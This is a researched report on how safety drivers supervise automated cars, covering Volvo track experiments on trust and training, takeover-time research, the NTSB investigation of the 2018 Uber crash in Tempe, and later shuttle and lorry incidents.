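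Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled lead car at up to 70 km/h. The Volvo drove almost faultlessly for 30 minutes on a rural test track near Gothenburg. Then an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, came into view more than 10 seconds ahead. The lead car soon hid the obstacle again, then swerved around it when the Volvo was about 3 seconds away.

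In the first experiment, 30 participants received brief instructions to supervise the car, and nothing reminded them to watch the road. The car braked for the obstacle by itself at a time to collision of 2 seconds, and only one participant started steering before it braked. Eleven had looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a stretch during the drive. The longest glance away lasted almost 40 seconds, and one participant was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Sixteen participants felt no urge to intervene, and their most common explanation was that they trusted the car.

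In the second and third experiments the car did not brake, and the researchers tried two ways of keeping drivers ready, one of which was to give them better information. Participants in the second experiment read a two-page manual on the car's limits and their own responsibility. Those in the third had half an hour of training, most of them between one day and two weeks before the drive. Instructors told them that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake for these or steer around them.

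Both experiments also used reminders. A warning appeared when a driver looked away for too long, and half the drivers in the third experiment also got one when they took their hands off the wheel.

| Experiment | Information | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Two-page manual | Eyes on road | Rubbish bag | 5 of 16 |
| Third | Training | Eyes on road | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
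| Third | Training | Eyes on road | Rubbish bag | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |
| Third | Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Rubbish bag | 4 of 15 |

In all, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. The reminders did improve attention. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than 8 seconds, and the five who crashed had their eyes on the road throughout the last 5 seconds. Victor and colleagues concluded that a driver has to look at a threat and also understand that the car will not deal with it.

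The interviews support this. One driver was about to steer but held back because "I thought the car would steer away from the bag". Of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Some said they trusted the car because it had kept its lane and its distance so well. They had never seen it avoid an obstacle, but they inferred that it could from how smoothly it drove otherwise.

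Halfway through the second experiment, the car slowly drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did not stop it. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 still hit the bag, even though the automation had already failed once. Either the drivers had regained their trust by then or they did not connect a steering fault with a failure to avoid obstacles.

The third experiment is the most worrying for a company that briefs its safety drivers on an update. Instructors accurately warned the drivers about the situation they later met, and 16 of 60 still crashed. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust built up by driving can override what people learned beforehand. Weeks of driving the old version could therefore override a briefing on a new braking point.

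The 28% may not apply to public roads. The participants knew they were in a test, with researchers in the car and no other traffic. Some said afterwards that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment chose not to intervene. The study also had no group that drove manually, so it did not measure how many people driving without automation would have hit an obstacle that reappeared 3 seconds ahead.

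Inattention also played some part. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced away in the last 5 seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, all but one of the 76 drivers watched the road throughout the last 2 seconds. Some of the drivers who crashed had therefore looked back at the road in time to see the obstacle, but had spent less time taking in the situation.

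### Hands on the wheel

Many carmakers treat a hand on the wheel as evidence that the driver is supervising. To find out whether keeping a hand there helps, Pipkorn and colleagues reviewed videos of the same 76 drivers and noted when each first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked.

Drivers required to keep their hands on the wheel reacted no earlier than those without the requirement. They typically started steering 1.3 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.6 seconds for the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. In the third experiment, 9 of 30 drivers with the requirement crashed, compared with 7 of 30 without it. With groups this small, a moderate benefit or harm could have gone undetected.

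Trust was much more closely linked to whether drivers crashed. Afterwards, 46 drivers reported high trust in the car to handle the obstacle, and 26 reported low trust. All 21 who crashed were in the high-trust group. Both groups typically first looked surprised about 7.5 seconds before the obstacle, so the high-trust drivers noticed that something was happening no later than the others. But they typically steered later, 1.10 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.91 seconds for the low-trust drivers. A third of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel.

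At 70 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 27 m to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.4 seconds. The typical low-trust driver acted early enough to prevent a collision by braking alone, but the typical high-trust driver, who acted 0.8 seconds later, did not. Most participants escaped by steering, which was easier on a track with no oncoming traffic than it would be on a busy street.

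Because the drivers rated their trust only after the event, those who had crashed may have reported high trust to explain the crash. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore claim only that high trust was associated with crashing, not that it caused the crashes. High trust also did not always lead to a crash, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. The researchers suggest that those 25 were still following the movement of the car ahead, while the others were watching only the general situation. A driver watching only the general situation has to start predicting distances again before noticing that something is wrong.

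Holding the wheel may help more in other kinds of failure. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green, in which drivers who had ignored visual reminders were more successful at correcting a silent drift out of the lane when they were required to hold the wheel. They also suggest that a driver already holding the wheel might counter a sudden wrong turn by reflex. A failure to brake does not move the wheel, so a driver holding it would feel no such cue.

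### Training that matched the car and training that did not

Drivers in the Volvo study had accurate information but did not always act on it. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, deliberately gave some drivers inaccurate information. They worked at Virginia Tech on a project for NHTSA, and modified a 2015 Infiniti Q50 so that its steering assistance could run with high or low capability. They trained 96 drivers to expect one level or the other. Two groups had training that matched the car, a third expected too much of it, and a fourth expected too little.

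Participants first drove on public roads and then on a test track, where they completed 12 trials while texting, watching a video or doing nothing else. In the seventh trial, either the car began to leave its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly came into view ahead.

On public roads, the odds that a driver kept both hands off the wheel most of the time were about three times as high after the high-expectation training, regardless of the car's capability. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 9.3, so the true effect could be almost nothing or very large. On the track, drivers looked away most when they had received the high-expectation training and the car was highly capable.

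But neither training nor capability measurably changed how long it took to resolve the emergency. In 13 cases the driver had not reacted when the experimenter stepped in after 6 seconds. Several drivers in every group were looking ahead but did not brake for the slow vehicle, and told the researchers they wanted to "see what the car would do". Waiting was reasonable in this experiment because the cruise control could slow the car enough, but a driver whose cruise control had failed would have seen the same thing while waiting.

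The surprise made drivers look away from the road less for the rest of the session, especially during the video task, when the share of time they spent looking away fell by 8 percentage points. Their reported trust in the car did not fall significantly.

The drivers who expected too much of the car had something close to an outdated mental model, but their expectations came from a training session shortly before the drive, whereas a safety driver's come from repeated experience. The Volvo result suggests that experience has more influence than training.

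### How fast drivers learn a system

Experience can also correct a wrong description. Russell and colleagues summarise a 2013 simulator study in which Beggiato and Krems gave people correct, incomplete or wrong descriptions of adaptive cruise control. As the participants drove, their mental models converged on how the system worked.

*An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), in which 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times over two months. The participants learned most in the first drive, and their understanding levelled off after the fifth, or about 185 km. But they seemed less aware of limits they had not encountered themselves.

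Carney and colleagues followed 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. The owners took the same test six times over six months. It had 20 true-or-false questions and three traffic scenes in which they had to predict what the car would do. Scores rose, mainly because the owners learned more about what the system could not do. Thirty of them then drove a simulator through unusual situations that tested those limits, but their test scores did not predict how well they responded.

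An earlier study in the same research programme had used screening and training to create one group of drivers with weak mental models of adaptive cruise control and another with strong ones. The drivers with weak models reacted more slowly or not at all when the system reached its limits. The new owners had learned by themselves, and the differences between their mental models may have been too small to affect their driving, or too small to detect with 30 people.

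These results suggest that the danger after an update depends on how often the changed behaviour occurs. If the car now brakes later at every junction, a safety driver should notice within a few drives, and the risk is greatest before then. If the update changes only how the car responds when someone steps out from behind a parked van, the driver may go months of ordinary driving without a chance to discover the change, even though this is the case in which the old expectation is most dangerous.

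### Handover times and silent failures

Most research on taking back control measures how long drivers take to do so after the car asks them. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies. On average, drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent and when they had already taken over in the same experiment. They took longer if they were using a handheld device or doing another task that made them look away. Requests by sound or vibration led to faster takeovers than a purely visual request or none. Age had no consistent effect.

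Drivers take over faster when the request is urgent, so a short takeover time is not necessarily a good one. According to Liang (2025), a traffic researcher at Delft University of Technology, the same meta-analysis shows that drivers with more time available generally take longer and perform better. In one experiment, drivers responded to an urgent alert in 2.3 seconds on average, but took 17 seconds when the car started with a calm message and a countdown, probably because they were using the time they had.

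Average takeover times also obscure the drivers who crash. *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of lecture slides by Martens and Zhang (2020), points out that the meta-analysis used each study's mean, so individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions are outliers among takeover times. Conditions with a longer mean also had a wider spread, so a company that based its safety margin on the average driver would make its largest errors in conditions where people are slow. The meta-analysis measured only when drivers took over, which is weak evidence of how well they then drove.

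Researchers measure these times from the takeover request, which tells the driver to act. When the car fails silently, the driver first has to stop expecting the car to act, and the measured times leave out this step, which is the most difficult. The 1.5 seconds assumed in the earlier example at 40 km/h also leaves it out, because it applies only to a driver who has already begun to react.

The Gothenburg experiments suggest that a takeover request helps drivers respond. When researchers later used an automated driving function that issued such a request before the same kind of obstacle, none of the drivers crashed. The request was not the only difference, because that function also did not require drivers to supervise it. Still, the request gave them an unmistakable sign that they had to act, which the Volvo participants lacked.

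Pipkorn and colleagues use the term "silent failure" only for a system that does not work as intended. They treat limits stated in the manual, such as not detecting a rubbish bag, as a separate category. This distinction matters to an engineer deciding what to repair, but a driver waiting for the car to brake gets no signal in either case. After an update that makes the car brake later, the driver can also be waiting without a signal while the system is working as intended.

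A car can announce only the problems it detects, so a developer cannot rely on it to announce every situation in which the driver has to intervene. If the software fails to recognise a pedestrian, that failure will not trigger a request. Test cars carry safety drivers to catch this kind of failure.

### A case for telling drivers less

In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) investigated whether some drivers are better off knowing less about their automation, whereas most of this research implies that drivers need to know more. In their design, the human drives while a camera tracks the driver's eyes. If the driver is distracted, the automation takes over until the driver looks back at the road. They reasoned that drivers who do not know the backup exists cannot rely on it and so neglect the road.

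Ninety-one students at Delft University of Technology used a desktop driving simulator for just under three minutes while doing a memory task on a second screen. Some supervised automated driving, with or without a hand on the wheel, some drove without automation, and the rest drove with the backup. Half of those with the backup had a display that showed whether it was in control. The other half had no display, and the researchers led them to believe they were driving an ordinary car.

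Each drive included a fallen tree, which gave drivers about 5 seconds to respond, and then a stalled motorcycle, which gave them about 2 seconds. In the supervised conditions, the automation was programmed to drive into both without warning. People supervising it were more distracted and more often failed to respond than people who drove themselves, with or without the backup. A hand on the wheel helped them respond, contrary to what Pipkorn and colleagues found on the test track. Hiding the backup's status had no appreciable negative consequences.

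This is evidence that silence about the backup can be harmless over three minutes, for students in a simple simulator. The drives were too short for participants to form habits around the hidden backup, or for the researchers to test the effect of changing it. Because of a technical fault, the eye tracker also took longer than planned to classify drivers as distracted or attentive.

Even if the result holds over longer periods, it applies only where drivers do the whole task as if they had no help. Boeing's MCAS was also a hidden aid to someone flying by hand, and it became dangerous when a faulty sensor made it work against the pilots. A developer cannot hide such help from safety drivers, since their job is to recognise faults. The useful lesson from Delft for safety drivers is that someone already driving does not need to regain awareness of the road before taking control.

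### Recent experiments and the change they leave out

More recent work again found that drivers respond later with automation, this time to hazards that include pedestrians. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compared the two modes in a simulator, by day and at night. In the three events where a hazard materialised, drivers using Level 2 automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later, with less time left to avoid a collision. When driving manually, most people acted early instead of waiting until they had to. One likely reason for the difference is that hands-off drivers let their gaze wander more and look less at the road ahead and at places where danger may appear, according to evidence cited in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025).

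None of the experiments in this section tested a change of software version. Parasuraman and colleagues varied how often their routine failed, but not what it did when it worked. Russell and colleagues gave drivers a false picture of the car through training rather than an earlier version. In *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), 40 people completed two simulator drives of about 15 minutes before a third in which the automation failed either early or late. This is closer to a software update because the drivers had time to get used to the system first, but it tested a failure rather than a new behaviour that the engineers intended.

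In a direct test, people would learn one braking point over many drives. Researchers would then make the car brake later, telling only some of the participants. Next, they would make the car fail to brake and measure how long each group waited to intervene. Comparing these groups with a third that had driven only the new version would separate the effect of the old habit from that of the later braking itself. Simulator studies of updates have since examined parts of this problem.

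Until someone runs such a test, the Volvo study is the nearest guide to how strong the old expectation might be, but it could understate or overstate that strength. The expectation could be harder for a safety driver to give up after an update, because the car had shown the ability every day until then, whereas the drivers in the study relied on an ability they had never seen. On the other hand, safety drivers are trained to look for faults, and Volvo's researchers deliberately excluded such people from their sample.

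## The 2018 Tempe crash: braking thresholds and the operator's part

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system that Uber was developing. A safety driver, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, sat alone behind the wheel and looked up from the centre console about a second before the impact.

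The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash for 20 months and published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. Uber had limited how hard its software could brake, and when a situation required harder braking, the operator had to prevent the collision.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The software decided whether to brake by predicting where each object would go. It first classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Then it predicted a path from the typical goal of that class and the object's past positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally follow the lane. An object in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions and started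 again.

Herzberg was crossing away from any crosswalk, and the software did not assume that pedestrians might do that. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the investigation's working papers, reconstructs what happened from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still, out of the car's way | None |
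| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, out of the car's way | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and standing still | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, out of the car's way | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
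| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors tracked Herzberg for the whole 5.6 seconds. But the software kept discarding her past positions, which were the evidence that she was crossing. The car hit her at 63 km/h (39 mph), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

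### What counted as an emergency

Uber defined an emergency as one in which preventing a collision would require braking above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. At 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so Uber's software could not use all of the car's braking power.

The software braked by itself within these limits, but beyond them it held back its braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. The car did not signal when the delay began.

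If the car could now avoid the collision within the limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact, so it braked least in the emergencies that needed the most braking. A hazard that already needs more braking than the limits allow will usually need even more a second later, unless someone moves out of the way or the software has misjudged the situation.

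The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much difference this made. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. Even braking at 7 m/s² from that instant, it would have needed about 27 m to stop, so the software could not have stopped the car short of Herzberg within its limits. But if it had braked at once and kept to its jerk limit, the car would have hit her more slowly, at about 56 km/h. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. These estimates assume that the brakes respond instantly and that Herzberg would still have been in the way.

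Action suppression was also too short to serve as a handover. It lasted one second, whereas the earlier example at 40 km/h allowed a driver 1.5 seconds to react. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. An operator could prevent the collision only by seeing Herzberg and reacting well before the car gave any sign of trouble.

The two limits divided the driving between the software and the operator, who could not see where that division was. No display could have helped much, because the car was in automated mode on both sides of the division. To know whose job it was to brake, an operator would have had to estimate whether the situation needed braking harder than 7 m/s². Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not when the software had merely misclassified something.

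Switching to automated mode also turned off a backup, the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and worked whenever a person was driving. It was turned off because its radar used the same frequencies as the radar in Uber's system, and the brakes had no way of ranking commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system active, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

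### Why Uber left hard braking to the operator

Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because the software, which was still in development, sometimes detected hazards that did not exist. Braking hard for each of them would have produced needless extreme manoeuvres.

Press reports suggest this was a real problem. An internal Uber document, which BuzzFeed obtained and CityLab (2018) summarised, covered one week of testing in March 2017. On one loop in Tempe, the cars averaged about 1.1 km between human interventions and 3.2 km between "bad experiences", Uber's term for hard braking, jerking and anything else that might startle a passenger. Business Insider interviewed a driver who said the hard braking had made him too sick to stand. A manager then tried the car himself and took drivers off that route until engineers had fixed the problem.

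Other accounts point to commercial pressure. Employees told Business Insider that Uber had turned off emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive on a ride planned for around April 2018. According to an article reposted by HITB, a technology news site, managers asked engineers in November 2017 to aim for no more than one bad experience per ride. Two days later, an email announced that the cars would no longer react to emergencies by themselves, for example by braking hard. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites two anonymous sources who claimed that Uber had also made the braking less sensitive to unidentified objects.

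These claims come from insiders, most of them anonymous, and the NTSB reported only the explanation about false alarms. The two motives are compatible, since braking for no reason is both a technical failure and unpleasant for passengers. Uber accepted later or weaker braking to reduce false stops, and relied on the operator to intervene when that braking was not enough.

### What the operator had learned

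Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, had joined Uber's test group in June 2017. That July, Uber trained her for about three weeks in company policy, handling the car and the limits of the automated system. On a closed course, trainees practised with motorised pedestrian dummies, some of which crossed away from a crosswalk. They also learned to hover their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. After written and driving tests, they drove on public roads with a mentor.

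By the night of the crash, Vasquez had supervised the car in automated mode for 152 hours, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. She had completed that 18 km route 73 times. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. When the software consistently classified such a person as a pedestrian, it could predict from their movement that they would cross, and respond correctly. An operator may therefore have seen the car handle several such people and concluded that it could handle them all. From the driver's seat, the operator could not see whether the classification was stable or kept changing.

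When Vasquez started, each car carried one person to watch the road and another to log anything unusual on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, and Vasquez switched to working alone on 25 October. Uber said that a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person, and that using one operator let it run more cars. But the remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice a hazard or a lapse in attention.

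### How operators heard about new software

Uber's operators attended a briefing in every shift on the latest testing or software upgrades, and a debriefing of 10 to 15 minutes afterwards. Their duties included adapting to upgrades and evaluating them. Uber's formal procedures already included the daily briefings that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium would recommend in 2019.

In describing these duties, the NTSB did not report what managers told operators in the briefings. A briefing could have listed new features without mentioning when the car would not brake. The crash car and the rest of Uber's XC90 fleet were running software version 2018.071.3p1. The first two parts of that number appear to be a date, the 71st day of 2018, or 12 March, six days before the crash. The NTSB did not give an installation date or describe what was new in that version.

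The reported email of November 2017 is the closest this case comes to an update that changed a threshold while a safety driver was at work. If the account is accurate, Vasquez supervised the car before and after Uber reduced its emergency braking. HITB's article does not establish whether operators learned of the change.

Even so, there is no evidence that an outdated mental model contributed to the crash. The NTSB concluded that the operator's knowledge of the system was not a factor. This finding concerns her general training and understanding, and the NTSB did not report what operators believed about the one-second delay. But she was not watching the road and had not seen the pedestrian, so she could not have been waiting for the car to brake.

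### Whether an attentive operator could have stopped the car

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and kept looking down for 5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

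The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash and called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had a camera pointed at each operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. When it checked, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine of them.

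To find out whether an attentive driver could have prevented the crash, the NTSB started from the point where the car left a long curve, 3.9 seconds and about 74 m before the impact. It calculated that a driver who braked as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. That limit is cautious. Braking at 9 m/s², the car needed about 22 m to stop, so the driver could have started braking as late as 2.6 seconds after the curve. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver would have had between 0.4 and 1.1 seconds to watch Herzberg and wonder whether the car would respond.

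That was enough for an operator who took responsibility for avoiding Herzberg as soon as they saw her, but not for one who waited for the car to react. The car started to slow about 1.5 seconds before the impact only because it was approaching a right turn, but an operator could have mistaken this for a response to her.

The NTSB was therefore probably right that an attentive operator would have had time to act, but such an operator might still not have acted. Its calculation assumed an attentive driver, not someone who had watched the car complete the same route dozens of times. In Volvo's track experiments, some supervising drivers hit the obstacle even though they were watching the road.

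### What changed, and what a returning operator had to relearn

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h (25 mph). By then, the car behaved very differently in an emergency:

| | March 2018 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision that the car cannot avoid within its limits | No emergency braking for 1 second, then an alert and gradual slowing | Immediate braking to reduce the force of the impact |
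| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Time to build up to 7 m/s² | 1.4 seconds | 0.35 seconds |
| Volvo's emergency braking in automated mode | Off | On |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Software assumes no goal of crossing | Software considers that they may cross |
| Object whose classification changes | Software discards its past positions | Software keeps its past positions |
| People in the car | One | Two |

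The NTSB listed no change to the 7 m/s² limit, and the build-up times in the table assume that it stayed the same. Uber first shortened the action suppression period to less than a second while testing the effect, and then removed action suppression altogether. Anyone who supervised the intermediate versions would have had to adjust more than once. To run both braking systems together, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority.

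Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through a software version from September 2018. In this simulation, the software correctly classified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. With the prediction changes, the car would have begun braking gently long before the situation counted as an emergency.

Most of these changes posed little risk to an operator who knew the March version. Someone who still expected the one-second delay would take over early, which is usually safe, if unnecessary. The new hard braking was riskier. The old software had to build up its braking gradually, so a returning operator who felt the car brake abruptly for no visible reason might well have taken it for a fault. In the March version, touching the accelerator or turning the wheel switched the automated system off at once. If that was still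 true, an operator who tried to correct the supposed fault would have cancelled the braking just when it was needed.

Operators also had more sounds to tell apart. The old system alerted them when it disengaged or began a controlled slowdown. In December, they might also hear Volvo's collision warning or a chime from a new camera that detected when they looked away from the road.

Uber required returning operators to take at least 30 hours of further training, which focused on driving skills and communication with the second person in the car. They also had to learn how Volvo's system worked. In its description of the training, the NTSB does not mention practice with the new emergency braking on a closed track. Such practice would have been the most direct way to replace the operators' old expectation.

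Uber reported that false alarms had not increased since it removed action suppression. But a single short loop at 40 km/h is a mild test, and Uber had tested at up to 72 km/h before the crash. If false alarms had returned at higher speeds, engineers would have had the same reason as before to delay braking. Restoring even a short delay would have been more dangerous than removing it, because operators would by then have been used to a car that braked at once.

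### The criminal case and the argument over blame

Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide.

In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, the operator's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. They denied that she had been watching the show and blamed Uber's safety practices and Arizona's light regulation. The streaming records show only that the show was playing, but the cabin camera recorded how often she looked down. The motion also claims that the NTSB saw her inattention as a direct consequence of Uber's negligence. This goes further than the NTSB did, since it listed Uber's failings as contributing factors and does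 not assign legal blame.

The lawyers argued that the grand jury had applied the wrong standard of care by comparing Vasquez with the driver of an ordinary car, when it should have compared her with another person supervising an automated one. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, similarly criticised the police for ignoring evidence that people perform worse when they supervise a self-driving car than when they drive.

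The experiments support the view that supervising an automated car is harder than it looks. This would be a strong defence for an operator who had been watching the road and braked too late because the car had always coped before. It is a weaker defence for one who was looking away, since Uber banned phone use and had trained its operators to stay ready to take over. But the difficulty of supervising does count against Uber's decision to rely mainly on a lone operator in any emergency that needed hard braking.

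In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because of the plea, no jury decided how much care the law expects from someone who supervises a self-driving car.

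## Test drivers since 2017: incidents, training and working practice

Vasquez was looking down when she needed to take control of the Uber car, so the Tempe crash is poor evidence about supervisors who watch the road but wrongly predict what the car will do. Several less serious collisions are more relevant, because the people involved had seen the hazard or were reacting to one. Neither investigators nor companies blamed any of these collisions on a software update.

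### A 3 m gap in Las Vegas

On 8 November 2017 a small electric shuttle, built by the French company Navya and run by the transport company Keolis, began carrying the public around a loop in downtown Las Vegas. That day, with seven passengers and an attendant aboard, it approached a lorry that was reversing into an alley. According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019), the shuttle detected the lorry at 45 m, began to slow at 30 m and stopped about 3 m away, the distance Navya had programmed it to keep from any obstacle in its path. Eleven seconds later the lorry's front tyre hit the shuttle, causing minor damage.

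The lorry driver had seen the shuttle and knew it was automated. He assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away, and turned to watch a pedestrian on the other side. The NTSB named his reversing and his assumption about the shuttle as the probable cause. The shuttle stood still 3 m from the lorry, which would have been plenty of room behind a parked van, while the lorry closed the gap at an average of about 1 km/h.

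The attendant had read the situation correctly and pressed the emergency stop just before the shuttle halted by itself. To sound the horn or move the shuttle, he needed a hand-held controller, which was in a storage compartment at one end of the cabin. He considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and Keolis did not intend manual mode for emergencies. Yet when Keolis applied to import the shuttle, it had told NHTSA that trained drivers would sit where they could take control. The NTSB listed the attendant's position as a contributing factor. Keolis began having attendants take out the controller at the start of every trip.

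The lorry driver misjudged how the shuttle would behave, rather than which mode it was in. The evidence is strong because the NTSB interviewed both men and checked Navya's account against video from the shuttle. The case also extends the update problem to people outside the vehicle, who learn how it behaves by sharing a street with it. If an update shortened the stopping gap, Keolis could brief its attendants but would have no practical way to brief every delivery driver in the city.

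### A restart in Tokyo

On 26 August 2021 one of Toyota's e-Palette shuttles hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a visually impaired judo competitor, in the athletes' village at the Tokyo Paralympics. Toyota had described the shuttle as a Level 4 vehicle with a safety operator on board. Toyota (2021) reported that the shuttle was turning right at a junction without signals when it detected a person and stopped. The operator judged the way clear and started it again. The operator then began to slow down by hand, the sensors detected a pedestrian and triggered the automatic brakes, and the operator applied the emergency brake, but the shuttle did not stop in time. The US Department of Transportation's *Add Auditory-Warning Systems to AV Shuttles to Ensure Pedestrian Safety* (2023) gives the shuttle's speed as only 1 to 2 km/h, but the BBC's *Tokyo 2020* reported that Kitazono's cuts and bruises kept him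 out of his event.

Japanese newspapers summarised in Firstpost's *Tokyo Paralympics 2020* reported that the two operators on board had noticed Kitazono but thought he would stop as the shuttle approached. On that account, they misjudged what a pedestrian would do, and nothing suggests that they mistook the mode or had an outdated mental model of the braking.

Pressing start after an automatic stop is much like pressing the accelerator when a new software version brakes earlier than expected. In both cases a person decides that the machine has no good reason to stop. It is less clear whether the Tokyo operators overruled a correct stop, because Toyota's analysis does not identify the person for whom the shuttle first stopped, who may have been someone other than Kitazono. The evidence is Toyota's own account and press reports, and in both the operator restarted the shuttle.

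Toyota responded by having operators control acceleration, braking and stopping by hand when the service resumed on 31 August. It also made the warning sound louder and added crew, and the organisers raised the number of guides at junctions from 6 to more than 20. Staff trained and did test runs before the restart. This change in the division of duties was as large as any that a software update is likely to bring, and everyone on board knew about it.

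### Old commands in Tucson and Hachioji

On 6 April 2022, a lorry using TuSimple's automated driving technology veered left on a motorway in Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. A safety driver and an engineer were in the cab. The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) drew on an internal report in which the company blamed someone in the cab for not properly restarting the system before engaging it. The software then carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. At 105 km/h (65 mph), a lorry covers about 4.4 km in that time.

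If this account is right, the crew's mistake was mode confusion. They believed they were engaging a working system, but TuSimple told NHTSA, in a filing quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking, that the system's computer had not initialised. A mode error also requires a machine that accepts the mistaken input, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including Koopman, focused on this. They told the Journal that a safety driver should never be able to engage a system that isn't working properly, that the lorry should have rejected any command more than a few hundredths of a second old, and that it should not have been able to turn so sharply at that speed.

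TuSimple afterwards changed the software so that nobody could engage the system until it was fully functional. For this kind of mode confusion, a lock-out is better than a clearer display because it works even if the crew doesn't notice the display. It would not help someone who engages a fully functional system but misjudges where it will brake.

The evidence is fairly good on the sequence of events but weaker on responsibility. The internal report and the filing both come from TuSimple, which called the crash a human error, according to Transport Topics' *TuSimple Cleared by FMCSA Over 2022 Arizona Incident*. TuSimple (2023) announced that the federal lorry regulator had closed its investigation without penalties, but that decision does not settle whether the crew or the software was more at fault.

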